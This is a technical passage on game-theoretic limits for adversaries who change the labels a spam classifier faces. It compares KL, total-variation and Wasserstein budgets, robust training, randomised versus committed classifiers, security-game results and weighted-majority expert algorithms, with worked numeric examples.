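A penalty on KL divergence is only one way to limit an adversary, and λ is hard to interpret in terms of flipped labels. The table compares the KL penalty with four other limits, starting from an error of 5%. The last three rows concern a single email whose label differs from the prediction 5% of the time.

| Limit on the adversary | Error after the attack | Size needed for 50% | Highest error |
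|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at rate *r* | 0.05 + 0.90*r* | *r* = 0.5 | 95%, at *r* = 1 |
| *k* chosen flips among *n* labels | 0.05 + *k*/*n* | 45 in 100 | 100%, at 95 in 100 |
| Total-variation budget *t* | 0.05 + *t* | *t* = 0.45 | 100%, at *t* = 0.95 |
| KL budget | the *e* at which KL((*e*, 1−*e*)‖(0.05, 0.95)) equals the budget | 0.83 nats | 100%, at 3.00 nats |
| KL charge at strength λ | log-odds rise by λ | λ = 2.94 | approaches 100% |

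The factor 0.90 in the first row is 0.95 − 0.05, because random flips also correct some errors. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the most that the probability of any event can differ between them. An adversary with a budget of size *t* can therefore raise the probability that the label differs from the prediction by at most *t*, and it can reach this maximum by changing the label alone.

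The KL budget behaves differently because the smallest changes use up hardly any of it. At small λ, the expected number of errors rises by about λVar(W), while the KL divergence is only about ½λ²Var(W). A small budget of δ nats therefore raises the expected number of errors by about √(2δVar(W)), proportional to the standard deviation rather than the variance. In the single-email case, a budget of 0.01 nats raises the error from 5% to 8.4%, and 0.02 nats raises it to nearly 10%. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the same quantity, √2 times the standard deviation of the losses, to measure worst-case sensitivity under a related budget, the modified chi-squared divergence.

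An adversary with a fixed number of flips, unlike one under a KL limit, can change a label that was certain. Which adversary is more realistic depends on where uncertainty about the labels comes from. If a data set records one label per email, every label looks certain, and an owner who used those records as the prior would conclude that a KL adversary could do nothing. The KL model therefore requires an estimate of how often each kind of email could have received the other label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) bounds a model's error on new data by its error on old data plus a measure of the shift. It allows for random labels by treating the label at each input as a draw from a distribution, and it criticises earlier theories for assuming that a function fixes the label.

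Wasserstein distances give yet another kind of limit. A Wasserstein distance is the least cost of transporting probability from one distribution to another, and the modeller decides what the transport costs. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, moving an example from (*x*, *y*) to (*x*′, *y*′) costs

‖*x* − *x*′‖ + κ|*y* − *y*′|,

where κ sets the price of changing a label. With labels coded as −1 and +1, a flip costs 2κ. If inputs can't move at all, an average budget of ε per email pays for flipping a share ε/(2κ) of the labels, so an initial error of 5% becomes 5% + ε/(2κ). If inputs can move too, the cheapest way to spoil a correct answer is to push the input across the boundary when that costs less than 2κ and to flip the label otherwise.

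When κ, the penalty for changing a label, is infinite, the adversary can change only the inputs. This is the case in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), which requires the transport to preserve labels. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) keeps κ finite, so its adversary can change both inputs and labels. The penalty is the same whether or not a label was in doubt, so this adversary has no reason to change the doubtful labels first.

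How much label flipping a given radius allows also depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance. For wrongly recorded labels, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) bounds the distance of order *k* by 2ξ^(1/*k*). If ξ is the share of labels that flip, then 1% of flips needs a radius of 0.02 at order 1 but 0.2 at order 2.

### A worst case that leaves the ranking alone

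Researchers mostly use such limits for training. In distributionally robust optimisation, the developer specifies a set of distributions near the training distribution and looks for the classifier with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. One version penalises the adversary for KL divergence instead of limiting it. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) applies this version to medical images. Its imaginary adversary gives each training example a weight proportional to e^(β × loss), with β positive. This is the same formula as the environment's best response, with the loss on one example replacing the number of errors under one labelling.

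Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification error, this kind of training often makes classifiers no better at withstanding an adversary. Their adversary reweights pairs of inputs and labels, within a budget set by an *f*-divergence, a family that includes KL. If one classifier has a lower ordinary error than another, it also has a lower worst-case error, unless the budget is large enough to push the better classifier's error to 100%.

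The proof uses the fact that each prediction is either right or wrong. Suppose an adversary gives different weights to different wrong answers. Replacing those weights with their average leaves the error unchanged and, because *f* is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The same is true of the right answers. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, one for everything the classifier gets wrong and one for everything it gets right. For a given budget, the classifier's ordinary error is the only property of the classifier that affects the worst-case error.

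For KL, this is the calculation in the budget table. A budget of 0.83 nats raises a classifier with 5% error to 50% and one with 10% error to 63%. The 10% classifier reaches 100% error at 2.30 nats, and the 5% classifier at 3.00. The 10% classifier never has the lower error at any budget, so the adversary gives the owner no reason to switch to it.

Developers usually train on a smoother substitute for the error count, and the weights do affect the classifier this produces. Hu and colleagues show that the result of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises badly misclassified examples more heavily and so makes the classifier sensitive to outliers. They trained linear classifiers on eight data sets with a KL budget of 0.5. On the MNIST handwritten digits, ordinary training gave a test error of 10.0% and robust training 11.5%. By the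 theorem, the classifier with the higher ordinary error does no better in the worst case either.

The results of Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, support the same conclusion. When they tuned the methods on clean images, tilting the training weights by a KL rule gave 26.0% error on corrupted images, against 25.1% for ordinary training. On a test of human preferences between answers, the figures were 49.2% and 49.0%. Tuning on corrupted images from the same category as the test images lowered the tilted method's error slightly, to 24.4%. These tests changed the inputs or the topic, so they don't show how a classifier trained this way would do against an adversary who changes labels. Their framework includes a step that perturbs the labels, with a pessimistic setting called "adversarial label shift", but their comparisons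 used only the milder label methods, label smoothing and label relaxation.

Giving more weight to the worst-classified examples is particularly unhelpful when those examples were recorded incorrectly. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore reverses the adversary's aim by choosing the distribution with the lowest loss from a similar set. This gives less weight to examples the model fits poorly, on the assumption that their labels are more likely to be wrong.

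### When only the labels can change

Hu and colleagues' theorem requires an adversary who can change how often each input occurs. If a classifier always fails on a certain kind of email, their adversary can send more of that kind. An adversary who controls only the labels cannot change the mix of emails, and this restriction alone is enough to change which classifier is best.

In an example with 100 emails, 72 have certain labels, and each of the other 28 independently has its usual label 70% of the time. Filter A predicts the usual label for all 28 uncertain emails but gets 10 of the certain ones wrong. Filter B gets every certain email right but predicts the unusual label for all 28 uncertain ones.

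| Adversary's strength | Filter A's error | Filter B's error |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| λ = 1 | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| λ → ∞ | 38% | 28% |

Filter A is better without an adversary, but filter B overtakes it at λ ≈ 0.74. This is because filter A relies on emails with doubtful labels, which the adversary can change, while most of filter B's correct answers are on emails whose labels can't change. The same reversal happens when the adversary has a budget instead of a charge. A large enough KL budget for changing labels also leads to errors of 38% for filter A and 28% for filter B. Under the joint reweighting of Hu and colleagues, filter A would stay ahead until its error reached 100%.

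This example works because the owner has only two filters to choose from. If the owner could set the prediction for each email separately, and the labels were independent, predicting the usual label everywhere would be the best deterministic strategy at every λ. Adding the same amount to two log-odds doesn't change which is larger, so the prediction less likely to be wrong stays less likely to be wrong.

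Labels that change together can make that strategy fail too. Suppose two emails from the same campaign always have the same label, "spam" 52% of the time and "legitimate" 48% of the time. Predicting "spam" for both gives an expected error of 48%. Predicting "spam" for one and "legitimate" for the other always gives exactly one error, so the expected error is 50%. Because this error has zero variance, it stays at 50% however strong the adversary is, while the error from predicting "spam" for both reaches 53% at λ = 0.1 and keeps rising towards 100%.

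### Adversaries who change the proportions of groups

Hu and colleagues drew a practical lesson from their theorem, which is that a useful adversary needs some structure. They proposed dividing the data into groups and letting the adversary change only the proportions of the groups, not what is inside them. For one choice of divergence and a small budget δ, the worst-case error becomes

ordinary error + √δ × standard deviation of the error across groups.

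The second term does distinguish between classifiers with the same ordinary error, because some make errors evenly across groups and others mostly in one. On the "adult" data set, where the groups were the classes, training against this adversary cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. It didn't help on satellite images, where the worst-case error was 39.5% with ordinary training and 39.6% with training against the adversary.

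This adversary changes the proportions of the classes, which is label shift in the statistical sense, and does not relabel anything. The mathematics is still very close to that of the label-changing game, and it is even closer in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026). *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* combines the outputs of eight pre-trained language models, with weights chosen to withstand changes in class proportions. Its adversary makes the proportion of class *j* proportional to *q*ⱼ e^(*r*ⱼ/κ), where *q*ⱼ is the usual proportion of that class and *r*ⱼ is the expected loss on it. Here κ is a penalty per nat, so 1/κ plays the part of λ. This κ is unrelated to the penalty for a label flip in the Wasserstein models.

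Cetinkaya and colleagues do not guess how strong the adversary will be. They fix a tolerable loss τ, somewhat above the ordinary loss, and look for the smallest κ such that, for every change in the proportions,

loss ≤ τ + κ × KL divergence.

They call this κ the fragility of the combined model and choose the weights that minimise it. When τ is just above the ordinary loss, the fragility is approximately half the variance of the loss across classes, divided by the gap between τ and the ordinary loss. Half the variance appears because the variance is the slope of the expected loss with respect to 1/κ.

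They tested the weights in an extreme case, where every test example came from the class that the eight models found hardest on average. On film reviews graded from 1 to 5, the combination classified 36.3% correctly, against 32.5% for the best competing method and 28.3% for weights that minimised the average training loss. On questions sorted by type, the figures were 72.0%, 69.9% and 67.1%, in the same order. Because the hardest class was the same for every method, this test did not include an adversary who adapts to each combination. Raising τ lowered accuracy when the class proportions did not change.

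The same guarantee applies to an adversary who changes labels, with the distribution over labels in place of the class proportions. For the email with a 5% chance of error and a tolerance of 10%, the fragility is 0.73. Whatever the adversary does to the label, the expected error is at most 10% plus 73 percentage points for each nat of departure from the usual odds. A departure of 0.1 nats can't raise the expected error above 17.3%. The owner doesn't need to know λ to use this bound, but does need a good estimate of how often the label was unusual before any interference.

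## When does randomising the classifier help, and by how much?

Suppose a filter handles an email whose label differs from the filter's best guess 5% of the time. If the filter always gives its best guess, a change to the unusual label always causes an error. If it sometimes gives the other answer, the same change sometimes turns an error into a correct answer, so the adversary gains less from it. Randomising also adds errors, because the other answer is usually wrong.

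Write *e* for the prior probability that the label differs from the best guess, and *q* for the probability that the classifier gives the other answer. The expected number of errors is 1 − *q* if the label is unusual and *q* if it is the usual one. The adversary multiplies each label's weight by e^(λ × errors), so it multiplies the odds of the unusual label by

e^(λ(1−*q*)) / e^(λ*q*) = e^(λ(1−2*q*)).

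Let L = ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*], which is 2.94 when *e* is 5%. The log-odds of the unusual label start at −L and end at

−L + λ(1 − 2*q*).

The push on a deterministic classifier is therefore the full λ. It is half as large with *q* = 0.25 and zero with *q* = 0.5. The formulas and error rates for this email are derived here from Ortega and Legg's model and don't appear in their paper.

### The saddle point

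An owner who can react without any penalty (α → ∞) responds to given labels by always predicting whichever is more likely. If λ is at most L, the usual label remains at least as likely as the other even when the classifier never randomises. The owner then has no reason to change anything, so the saddle point is the deterministic classifier.

Above L this breaks down. If the classifier always gives the usual answer, the adversary makes the unusual label more likely, and the owner wants to switch. If the classifier always gives the unusual answer, the adversary pushes the label back to the usual one, and the owner wants to switch again. They can settle only where the two labels are equally likely, which requires λ(1 − 2*q*) = L, or

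1 − 2*q* = L/λ.

Both answers are then wrong half the time, so the expected error is 50%. For the 5% email and λ = 6, this gives *q* ≈ 0.25. A deterministic classifier would have an error of 95.5%.

Ortega and Legg also let a linear classifier react to an adversary, and it did better by randomising slightly. They set α to 10, so the classifier was not fully reactive. For the 5% email at λ = 6, an owner with α = 10 whose prior strategy is a fair coin would settle at *q* ≈ 0.27, with an error of 47.7%. This owner does better than a fully reactive one because the saddle point does not minimise the error.

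### Committing to a lower error

Now suppose the owner chooses *q* in advance, knowing how the adversary will respond, and cares only about errors. A trained classifier that nobody updates is a commitment of this kind. With *s* = 1 − 2*q*, the expected error is

1/2 + (*s*/2) tanh[(λ*s* − L)/2].

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between −1 and 1. It is negative as long as the usual label is still the more likely one, so the error is below 50% whenever the classifier gives the usual answer more often than not and λ*s* is below L. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives

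sinh(L − λ*s*) = λ*s*.

The strength λ appears only in the product λ*s*, so the best value of that product depends on *e* alone. For *e* = 5% it is 1.66, so the owner should stay deterministic up to λ = 1.66 and set *s* = 1.66/λ above that. The error is then about 50% minus 47/λ percentage points.

| λ | Deterministic | Saddle point | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% (*q* = 0) | 12.5% (*q* = 0) |
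| 2 | 28.0% | 28.0% (*q* = 0) | 26.5% (*q* = 0.08) |
| 4 | 74.2% | 50% (*q* = 0.13) | 38.2% (*q* = 0.29) |
| 6 | 95.5% | 50% (*q* = 0.25) | 42.2% (*q* = 0.36) |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% (*q* = 0.35) | 45.3% (*q* = 0.42) |

The row for λ = 2 shows why commitment can help even where the saddle point is deterministic. Without randomising, the label is unusual 28% of the time. Raising *q* from 0 to 1% replaces some answers that are wrong 28% of the time with answers that are wrong 72% of the time, which adds 0.44 percentage points of error. But it also makes the adversary push less, which lowers the probability of the unusual label by about 0.81 points. Overall, the error falls by about 0.37 points. At λ = 1, the same calculation shows that randomising increases the error.

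The saddle point does not achieve this gain because it is defined by the objective J, which adds the adversary's penalty to the owner's score. For given labels, the classifier does not affect the penalty, but an owner who commits in advance influences the labels and therefore the penalty. At the saddle point for λ = 6, the adversary's penalty is 0.83 nats, which adds as much to J as 0.14 of a correct answer. Under the best commitment, the penalty is only 0.17 nats. J is therefore higher at the saddle point (0.64) than under the best commitment (0.61), although the best commitment gets more answers right.

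J would be the right objective if the penalty were a real loss to the adversary and the filter's owner benefited from it. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, make this kind of assumption about defenders who plant decoys in a computer network. Their defender gains whatever the attacker spends, because decoys are partly meant to waste an attacker's effort. But if the penalty only represents how little the adversary knows, the owner gains nothing from it.

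The best commitment is not an equilibrium, so it works only if the owner sticks to it. Under it, the label is unusual only 22% of the time, so an owner who could secretly revise the classifier would always give the usual answer and get an error of 22%. Once the adversary found out, the error would rise to 95.5% at λ = 6.

The distinction is well known in game theory. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, study a rational player whose opponent makes noisy choices by quantal response. They define two solutions:

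- In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the rational player's strategy is a best response to the opponent's quantal response.
- In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the rational player commits to the strategy that pays most after the opponent has responded to it.

The saddle point for the 5% email is a quantal Nash equilibrium and the best commitment is a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, except that the adversary's prior is uneven. In any zero-sum game, the two solutions would coincide if both players were perfectly rational. Milec and colleagues show that they can differ when one player responds quantally. In their example, the leader has two moves and the follower has four. Both of the leader's moves have the same expected payoff at the quantal Nash equilibrium, so the leader has no reason to deviate while the follower's strategy stays fixed. But two other mixtures of those moves would give the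 leader a higher payoff once the follower had responded to them.

They also prove that, for any logit opponent, there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash strategy does worse than the ordinary Nash strategy, which assumes a perfect opponent. With one email, the ordinary Nash strategy is to flip a fair coin. Against an adversary with λ above L, the saddle point and the coin flip both have an error of 50%.

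### Many emails

With *n* emails, a randomised classifier is a distribution over rules that classify all of them. The adversary doesn't need to know this whole distribution. The expected number of correct answers under a labelling *z* is

U(*z*) = Σ Pr(the prediction for email *i* is *z*ᵢ), summed over the emails,

so only the prediction probabilities at each email affect the adversary's response. In Ortega and Legg's experiment with 25 inputs, the linear classifier had 625 possible settings, but with two classes, 25 probabilities are enough to work out the best response.

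Two owners with the same probabilities therefore face the same labels and have the same expected error, even if one draws afresh for every email and the other draws once for all of them. The number of errors can vary much more for the owner who draws once, because that draw decides every answer.

*Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) uses the same simplification for guards. There are 56 ways to assign three guards to eight targets, but the attacker's choice depends only on eight numbers, the probability that each target is guarded. Constraints on the guards can make some sets of probabilities impossible. For example, an air marshal can't take a flight from A to B and then one from C to D.

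The choice of classifiers imposes similar constraints. Take the four points on a line from earlier, with predictions − − + +, and suppose the owner wants to answer "+" at the leftmost point 10% of the time without changing the other predictions. No mixture of threshold rules can do this, because any threshold rule that gives "+" at the leftmost point also gives either "+" at the second point or "−" at the last two.

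If every prediction can be set separately and the labels are independent, the owner can solve the problem one email at a time. Doubtful emails need randomising first:

| Usual chance of error | Best commitment randomises above | Saddle point randomises above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | λ = 0.43 | λ = 0.85 |
| 5% | λ = 1.66 | λ = 2.94 |
| 1% | λ = 2.83 | λ = 4.60 |

Suppose the best guess has a 1% chance of being wrong on 90 of 100 emails and a 30% chance on the other 10. Against an adversary with λ = 2, a deterministic filter makes 13.8 errors on average. The best commitment randomises only the 10 doubtful emails, with *q* ≈ 0.39, and lowers the average to 11.0. With no adversary, the same randomising raises the average from 3.9 errors to about 5.5. Randomising the doubtful emails adds relatively few errors because the best guess on them was already often wrong.

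When labels change together, the owner may be able to hedge without any randomness, as with the two campaign emails earlier. Suppose the emails in a campaign of 100 all have the usual label 95% of the time and all have the other label 5% of the time. An adversary with λ = 0.06 gains as much from reversing the whole campaign as one with λ = 6 gains from reversing a single email. A filter that gives all 100 the usual answer has an error of 95.5%. If it instead gives the other answer to a fixed 36 of them, it makes 36 errors when the labels are the usual ones and 64 when they are reversed. The expected error is then 42%, the same as if it had randomised every email with *q* = 0.36, even if the adversary knows every prediction in advance.

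Between these two extremes, the best commitment can be hard to find. The error for a single email has only one minimum, but even Milec and colleagues' small example has three local optima. They prove that finding a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even zero-sum ones, so no known algorithm solves all such games quickly.

Security games have a structure that makes the problem easier. Yang and colleagues write the defender's expected payoff as a fraction, N(*x*)/D(*x*), where *x* lists the probabilities of guarding each target. To check whether the defender can achieve a payoff of at least *r*, they look for an *x* with

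*r*D(*x*) − N(*x*) ≤ 0.

A change of variables, *y*ᵢ = e^(−βᵢ*x*ᵢ), turns this check into a convex problem, which standard methods can solve. (The βᵢ here are constants that depend on the attacker's λ and payoffs, not the inverse temperature of the environment.) The algorithm, GOSAQ, starts with a range of possible payoffs and repeatedly halves it until the payoff of its solution is within any chosen distance of the best.

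Constraints on how guards can be assigned make the new problem non-convex. A second algorithm, PASAQ, then approximates the curves by straight segments. The US Coast Guard has put this kind of commitment into practice, using PASAQ in PROTECT, its system for scheduling patrols in the port of Boston.

### Misjudging the adversary

An owner has to choose *q* without knowing λ for certain. The next table gives the expected error for the 5% email under five values of *q*. In the last column, the adversary knows *q* and can choose either label without a penalty.

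| | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 5.0% | 28.0% | 74.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| *q* = 0.08 | 12.2% | 26.5% | 58.6% | 82.8% | 92% |
| *q* = 0.25 | 27.5% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 50.7% | 75% |
| *q* = 0.36 | 37.4% | 38.4% | 39.9% | 42.2% | 64% |
| *q* = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If there is no adversary, a classifier with *q* = 0.25 has an error of 27.5% instead of 5%. The best commitment against λ = 6 has an error of 37.4%, a loss of more than 30 percentage points. This fits Ortega and Legg's warning that an agent that fails to distinguish finely between environments will use strictly suboptimal strategies. Underestimating the adversary can increase the error even more. An owner who prepares for λ = 2 and meets λ = 6 has an error of 82.8%, about 40 points more than necessary.

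If the owner expects either no adversary or a strong one with λ = 6, some randomising lowers the error averaged over the two cases only when the chance of the adversary is above about one third. For most filters, that is a high probability to assume for any single email.

The saddle-point strategy looks better in this table than it did before. With *q* = 0.25, its error is 8 points higher than the best commitment's at λ = 6, but 10 points lower if there is no adversary. An owner who is unsure about λ might reasonably choose a *q* between 0.25 and the best commitment's value.

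Most published results on misjudged opponents come from security games. Rahman and colleagues compared two plans for placing decoys in a simulated network of 16 machines. One was the best commitment against a logit attacker with an assumed λ, and the other assumed a perfectly rational attacker. They varied both the assumed and the true λ from 0.5 to 50. The logit plan did better in all 36 combinations, by 0.03 to 0.49 points on an expected loss of about 77, and in every comparison in three further games.

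This is weaker evidence than it seems that a rough estimate of λ is enough. The comparison was with a plan for a perfect attacker rather than the best plan for the true λ, so it doesn't show how much worse a plan gets when λ is wrong. Also, in the results as labelled, the plan computed for λ = 10 does better against a true λ of 2 than the plan computed for λ = 2, which should be the best by definition. The small differences between plans may therefore not mean much.

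Rahman and colleagues attribute the logit plan's advantage to ties. The plan for a perfect attacker leaves five machines equally attractive and depends on the attacker picking the one that suits the defender. A logit attacker chooses evenly among them at every λ, so the logit plan gains whether or not its λ is right. The email has no comparable source of gain. Its plan for a perfect adversary is the fair coin, which gives an error of 50% at every λ, and the improvement from using *q* = 0.36 instead depends on λ.

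The same logit plan, tuned to λ = 2, also did better against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some that followed different rules. Four of the others, which mostly or always chose one particular best response, narrowly beat it. Milec and colleagues found a greater downside to exploiting an opponent's mistakes. In a card game with almost 100 million possible histories, a strategy aimed at a quantal opponent won 2.36 more than the value of the game, compared with 1.19 for a strategy close to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. But a perfect opponent could win 4.05 from the first strategy and only 0.12 from the second.

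*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested such commitments on people. The online game had eight gates, three of them guarded. Players saw the probability that each gate was guarded, along with the reward and penalty, and chose one gate to attack. At least 80 people played each version.

In all seven sets of payoffs, guard strategies based on quantal response did better on average than the maximin strategy, which plans for the worst possible choice. They did about equally well with λ set to 0.55 or 0.76, values estimated from different groups of players. But the maximin strategy usually had the better worst case, and its results varied less from player to player.

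The model also predicted players much better as a group than individually. Its predicted distribution over the gates was close to the real one, but about two thirds of the players chose a gate other than the one with the highest predicted probability. Some errors were systematic. In two further sets of payoffs, more than 10% of players attacked the least guarded gate, where the defender had a lot to lose, and a model that gave this gate extra weight did significantly better. An adversary who changes labels might have similar habits, and a single λ would not capture them.

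### Keeping the draw hidden

The adversary may know *q*, but the classifier's answer must stay hidden until the adversary has fixed the label, as with the coin-flipper in the bandit example. Rahman and colleagues make the same assumption about decoys, and the players in the gate game also knew the probabilities but not where the guards were.

If the adversary sees the answer first, it responds as it would to a deterministic classifier, and randomising increases the error. When the classifier gives the unusual answer, the adversary only has to make the usual label, which was already likely, slightly more likely. For the 5% email at λ = 2, the unusual answer is wrong 99.3% of the time, so randomising with *q* = 0.08 raises the overall error from 28.0% to 33.7%.

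The owner needs less secrecy against a stronger adversary. Suppose the adversary sees some of the answers in advance and knows only *q* for the rest. At λ = 2, the gain from *q* = 0.08 disappears if the adversary sees about one answer in five. At λ = 6 and *q* = 0.36, the adversary would have to see about 97% of the answers to remove the gain, because a deterministic classifier would be wrong almost every time.

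If the filter is drawn once and used all year, leaked answers can help the adversary predict later ones. Drawing a new filter for each email limits this, because a leaked answer then gives no information about the next one beyond *q*.

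## What if the opponent may choose the labels freely?

Until now the adversary has faced a KL penalty for departing from the usual labels. Without that penalty, and if either label is possible for every email, it can make any deterministic filter get every email wrong. It works out the filter's prediction for each email and chooses the other label.

As in the bandit example, predicting with a fair coin limits the error to 50%, and no other strategy has a better worst case. If the owner predicts "spam" with probability *p*, the adversary picks whichever label the owner predicts less often, so the error is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is at least 50%. By the same argument, the lowest worst-case error with *k* classes is 1 − 1/*k*, so with ten classes even the best strategy is wrong 90% of the time.

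The coin's result does not depend on the emails, so the coin is useless as a filter. A more useful guarantee requires either a lower standard for the owner or a limit on the labels the opponent may choose.

### Competing with the best of several filters

The more modest standard comes from prediction with expert advice. The owner has N "experts", which can be filters, people or rules of thumb. Emails arrive one at a time. For each email, the experts predict the label, the owner does too, and then the adversary chooses any label it likes. The owner's regret is the number of errors the owner makes minus the number made by the expert with the fewest by the end.

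Deterministic rules do badly even by this standard. The adversary can compute any such rule's prediction from the experts' predictions and the past labels, then choose the opposite label, so the owner makes T errors on T emails. Suppose that one expert always predicts "spam" and another always predicts "legitimate". Exactly one of them errs on each email, so the better one makes at most T/2 errors, and the owner's regret is at least T/2.

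Randomised weighted majority, which goes back to work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1989, avoids this:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. For each email, draw one expert with probability proportional to its weight and copy its prediction.
3. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−α), whether or not the owner drew that expert.

Here is a run with three filters and e^(−α) = ½, so that each error halves a filter's weight:

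| Email | Filters that are wrong | Weights of A, B and C beforehand | Owner's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | B | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | A and C | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | 0.83 |

The owner expects 2.05 errors, while the best filter, C, makes 1.

The total weight W gives a bound on the owner's errors. If *p* is the owner's chance of error on some email, then the wrong experts hold a share *p* of the weight. The update therefore multiplies W by 1 − (1 − e^(−α))*p*, which is at most e^(−(1−e^(−α))*p*). W starts at N, so once the owner's expected errors add up to M, it is at most N e^(−(1−e^(−α))M). But W also includes the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−α*m*) after *m* errors. Putting the two together,

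M ≤ (α*m* + ln N) / (1 − e^(−α)).

For the three filters this gives 3.58, so the actual 2.05 is well inside it. Over a long run the owner does better with a milder penalty. A sharper estimate of how fast W shrinks, known as Hoeffding's lemma, gives M ≤ *m* + (ln N)/α + αT/8. The best choice is α = √(8 ln N / T), and then

M ≤ *m* + √(T ln N / 2).

With 10 experts and 1,000 emails, α is about 0.14 and the expected regret is at most 34 errors, or 3.4 per 100 emails. With 100,000 emails, the expected regret is at most 0.34 errors per 100 emails.

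This guarantee limits regret but does not ensure accuracy. An adversary that only wants the owner to fail can pick the less favoured label every time and cause at least 500 expected errors in 1,000 emails. The bound then implies that the best expert made at least 466, so the owner had no good expert to follow. If one expert stays accurate, the owner will be nearly as accurate without knowing in advance which one to trust.

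The weights have the same form as the owner's best response in Ortega and Legg's game, P(*c*) ∝ Q(*c*)e^(αU(*c*)), except that the score on past labels replaces the expected score. The method depends on the owner continually updating the weights as new labels arrive. If the owner froze them after the first week, the adversary could choose the label they favoured less for every later email, and the experts' relative accuracy would no longer affect the owner's predictions.

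### Labels that must match the training data

An owner who has to choose a classifier before seeing any new labels needs to limit the adversary instead, for example by assuming that the new labels match the training data in certain averages. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, and Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, both build classifiers this way. Their adversary chooses the probability of each label given the input, subject to those averages, but cannot change how often each input occurs, so it is a label-changing adversary in the sense used here.

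Suppose half of all emails contain one link and half contain two. In the training data, 50% of the one-link emails and 75% of the two-link emails are spam. The owner records a single statistic, the average number of links per email, counted as positive for spam and negative for legitimate email. This average is 0.5, and the adversary may choose any labels that keep it at 0.5.

The next table compares two rules. One always predicts "spam". The other predicts "spam" for every two-link email and for a random 75% of the one-link emails.

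| Spam among one-link emails | Spam among two-link emails | Error of always "spam" | Error of the randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (training data) | 75% (training data) | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

All three rows have the same average, so the adversary would choose the second row against the filter that always predicts "spam". It gains nothing against the randomised rule, because every labelling with that average gives an error of 37.5%. No rule can guarantee less, since 37.5% is the lowest possible error even on the training labels. Any other deterministic rule has a worst-case error of at least 75%. Randomising also doesn't increase the error on the training labels here, because the one-link emails are evenly split between spam and non-spam.

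### Where the predictor randomises

To find such a rule in general, Fathony and colleagues replace the constraint on the averages with a score for each class at each input. Write *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the scores of two classes. The adversary now chooses the label that maximises the chance of error plus the score of the label it picks. If the owner predicts class 1 with probability *p*, the adversary gets

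- (1 − *p*) + *f*₁ by choosing label 1
- *p* + *f*₂ by choosing label 2.

The owner wants the larger of these to be as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the one and raises the other, so the best point is where they are equal:

*p* = (1 + *f*₁ − *f*₂)/2.

If this is below 0 or above 1, the owner uses 0 or 1 respectively. The owner therefore randomises only where the two scores differ by less than 1. In the example, the score difference in favour of "spam" is half the number of links, which gives probabilities of 75% and 100%. Farnia and Tse arrive at the same rule, using a linear function of the input as the score difference.

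The saddle point for a KL-limited adversary has the same form, with L/λ in place of the score difference. The owner gives the usual answer with probability (1 + L/λ)/2, capped at 1.

The scores themselves come from training. If *z* is the score difference in favour of the correct class, the owner chooses the feature weights that minimise the average over the training data of

max{0, (1 − *z*)/2, −*z*}.

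This is close to the hinge loss max{0, 1 − *z*} of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. Farnia and Tse point out that the hinge loss is an ad hoc substitute for counting errors, whereas their loss follows from the game. They also explain why randomising makes the problem easier to solve. Finding the deterministic linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, but randomised rules form a convex set, because any mixture of two randomised rules is also a randomised rule, and the minimax problem becomes convex.

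With more than two classes, the owner randomises among the highest-scoring ones. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 give probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If the lowest score falls to −0.4, that class gets 0% and the others get 55% and 45%. Fathony and colleagues find the set to randomise among by sorting the scores and adding classes from the top until another one would no longer help.

Both papers build on a 2004 result by Grünwald and Dawid, which Farnia and Tse extend to predictions that depend on an input. For a large class of losses, it makes no difference whether the owner or the adversary moves first. The adversary's best choice is the distribution with the highest "generalised entropy", meaning the loss under the best possible prediction. When the loss is a count of errors, an email that is spam 75% of the time has a generalised entropy of 25%.

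This suggests finding the worst distribution and then predicting the more likely label under it. Farnia and Tse warn that this shortcut can fail when the loss counts errors. In the link example, the training labels are already a worst case, and always predicting "spam" is a best response to them. But an owner who does that has an error of 50% once the adversary switches to the second row of the table.

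### How far the guarantee goes

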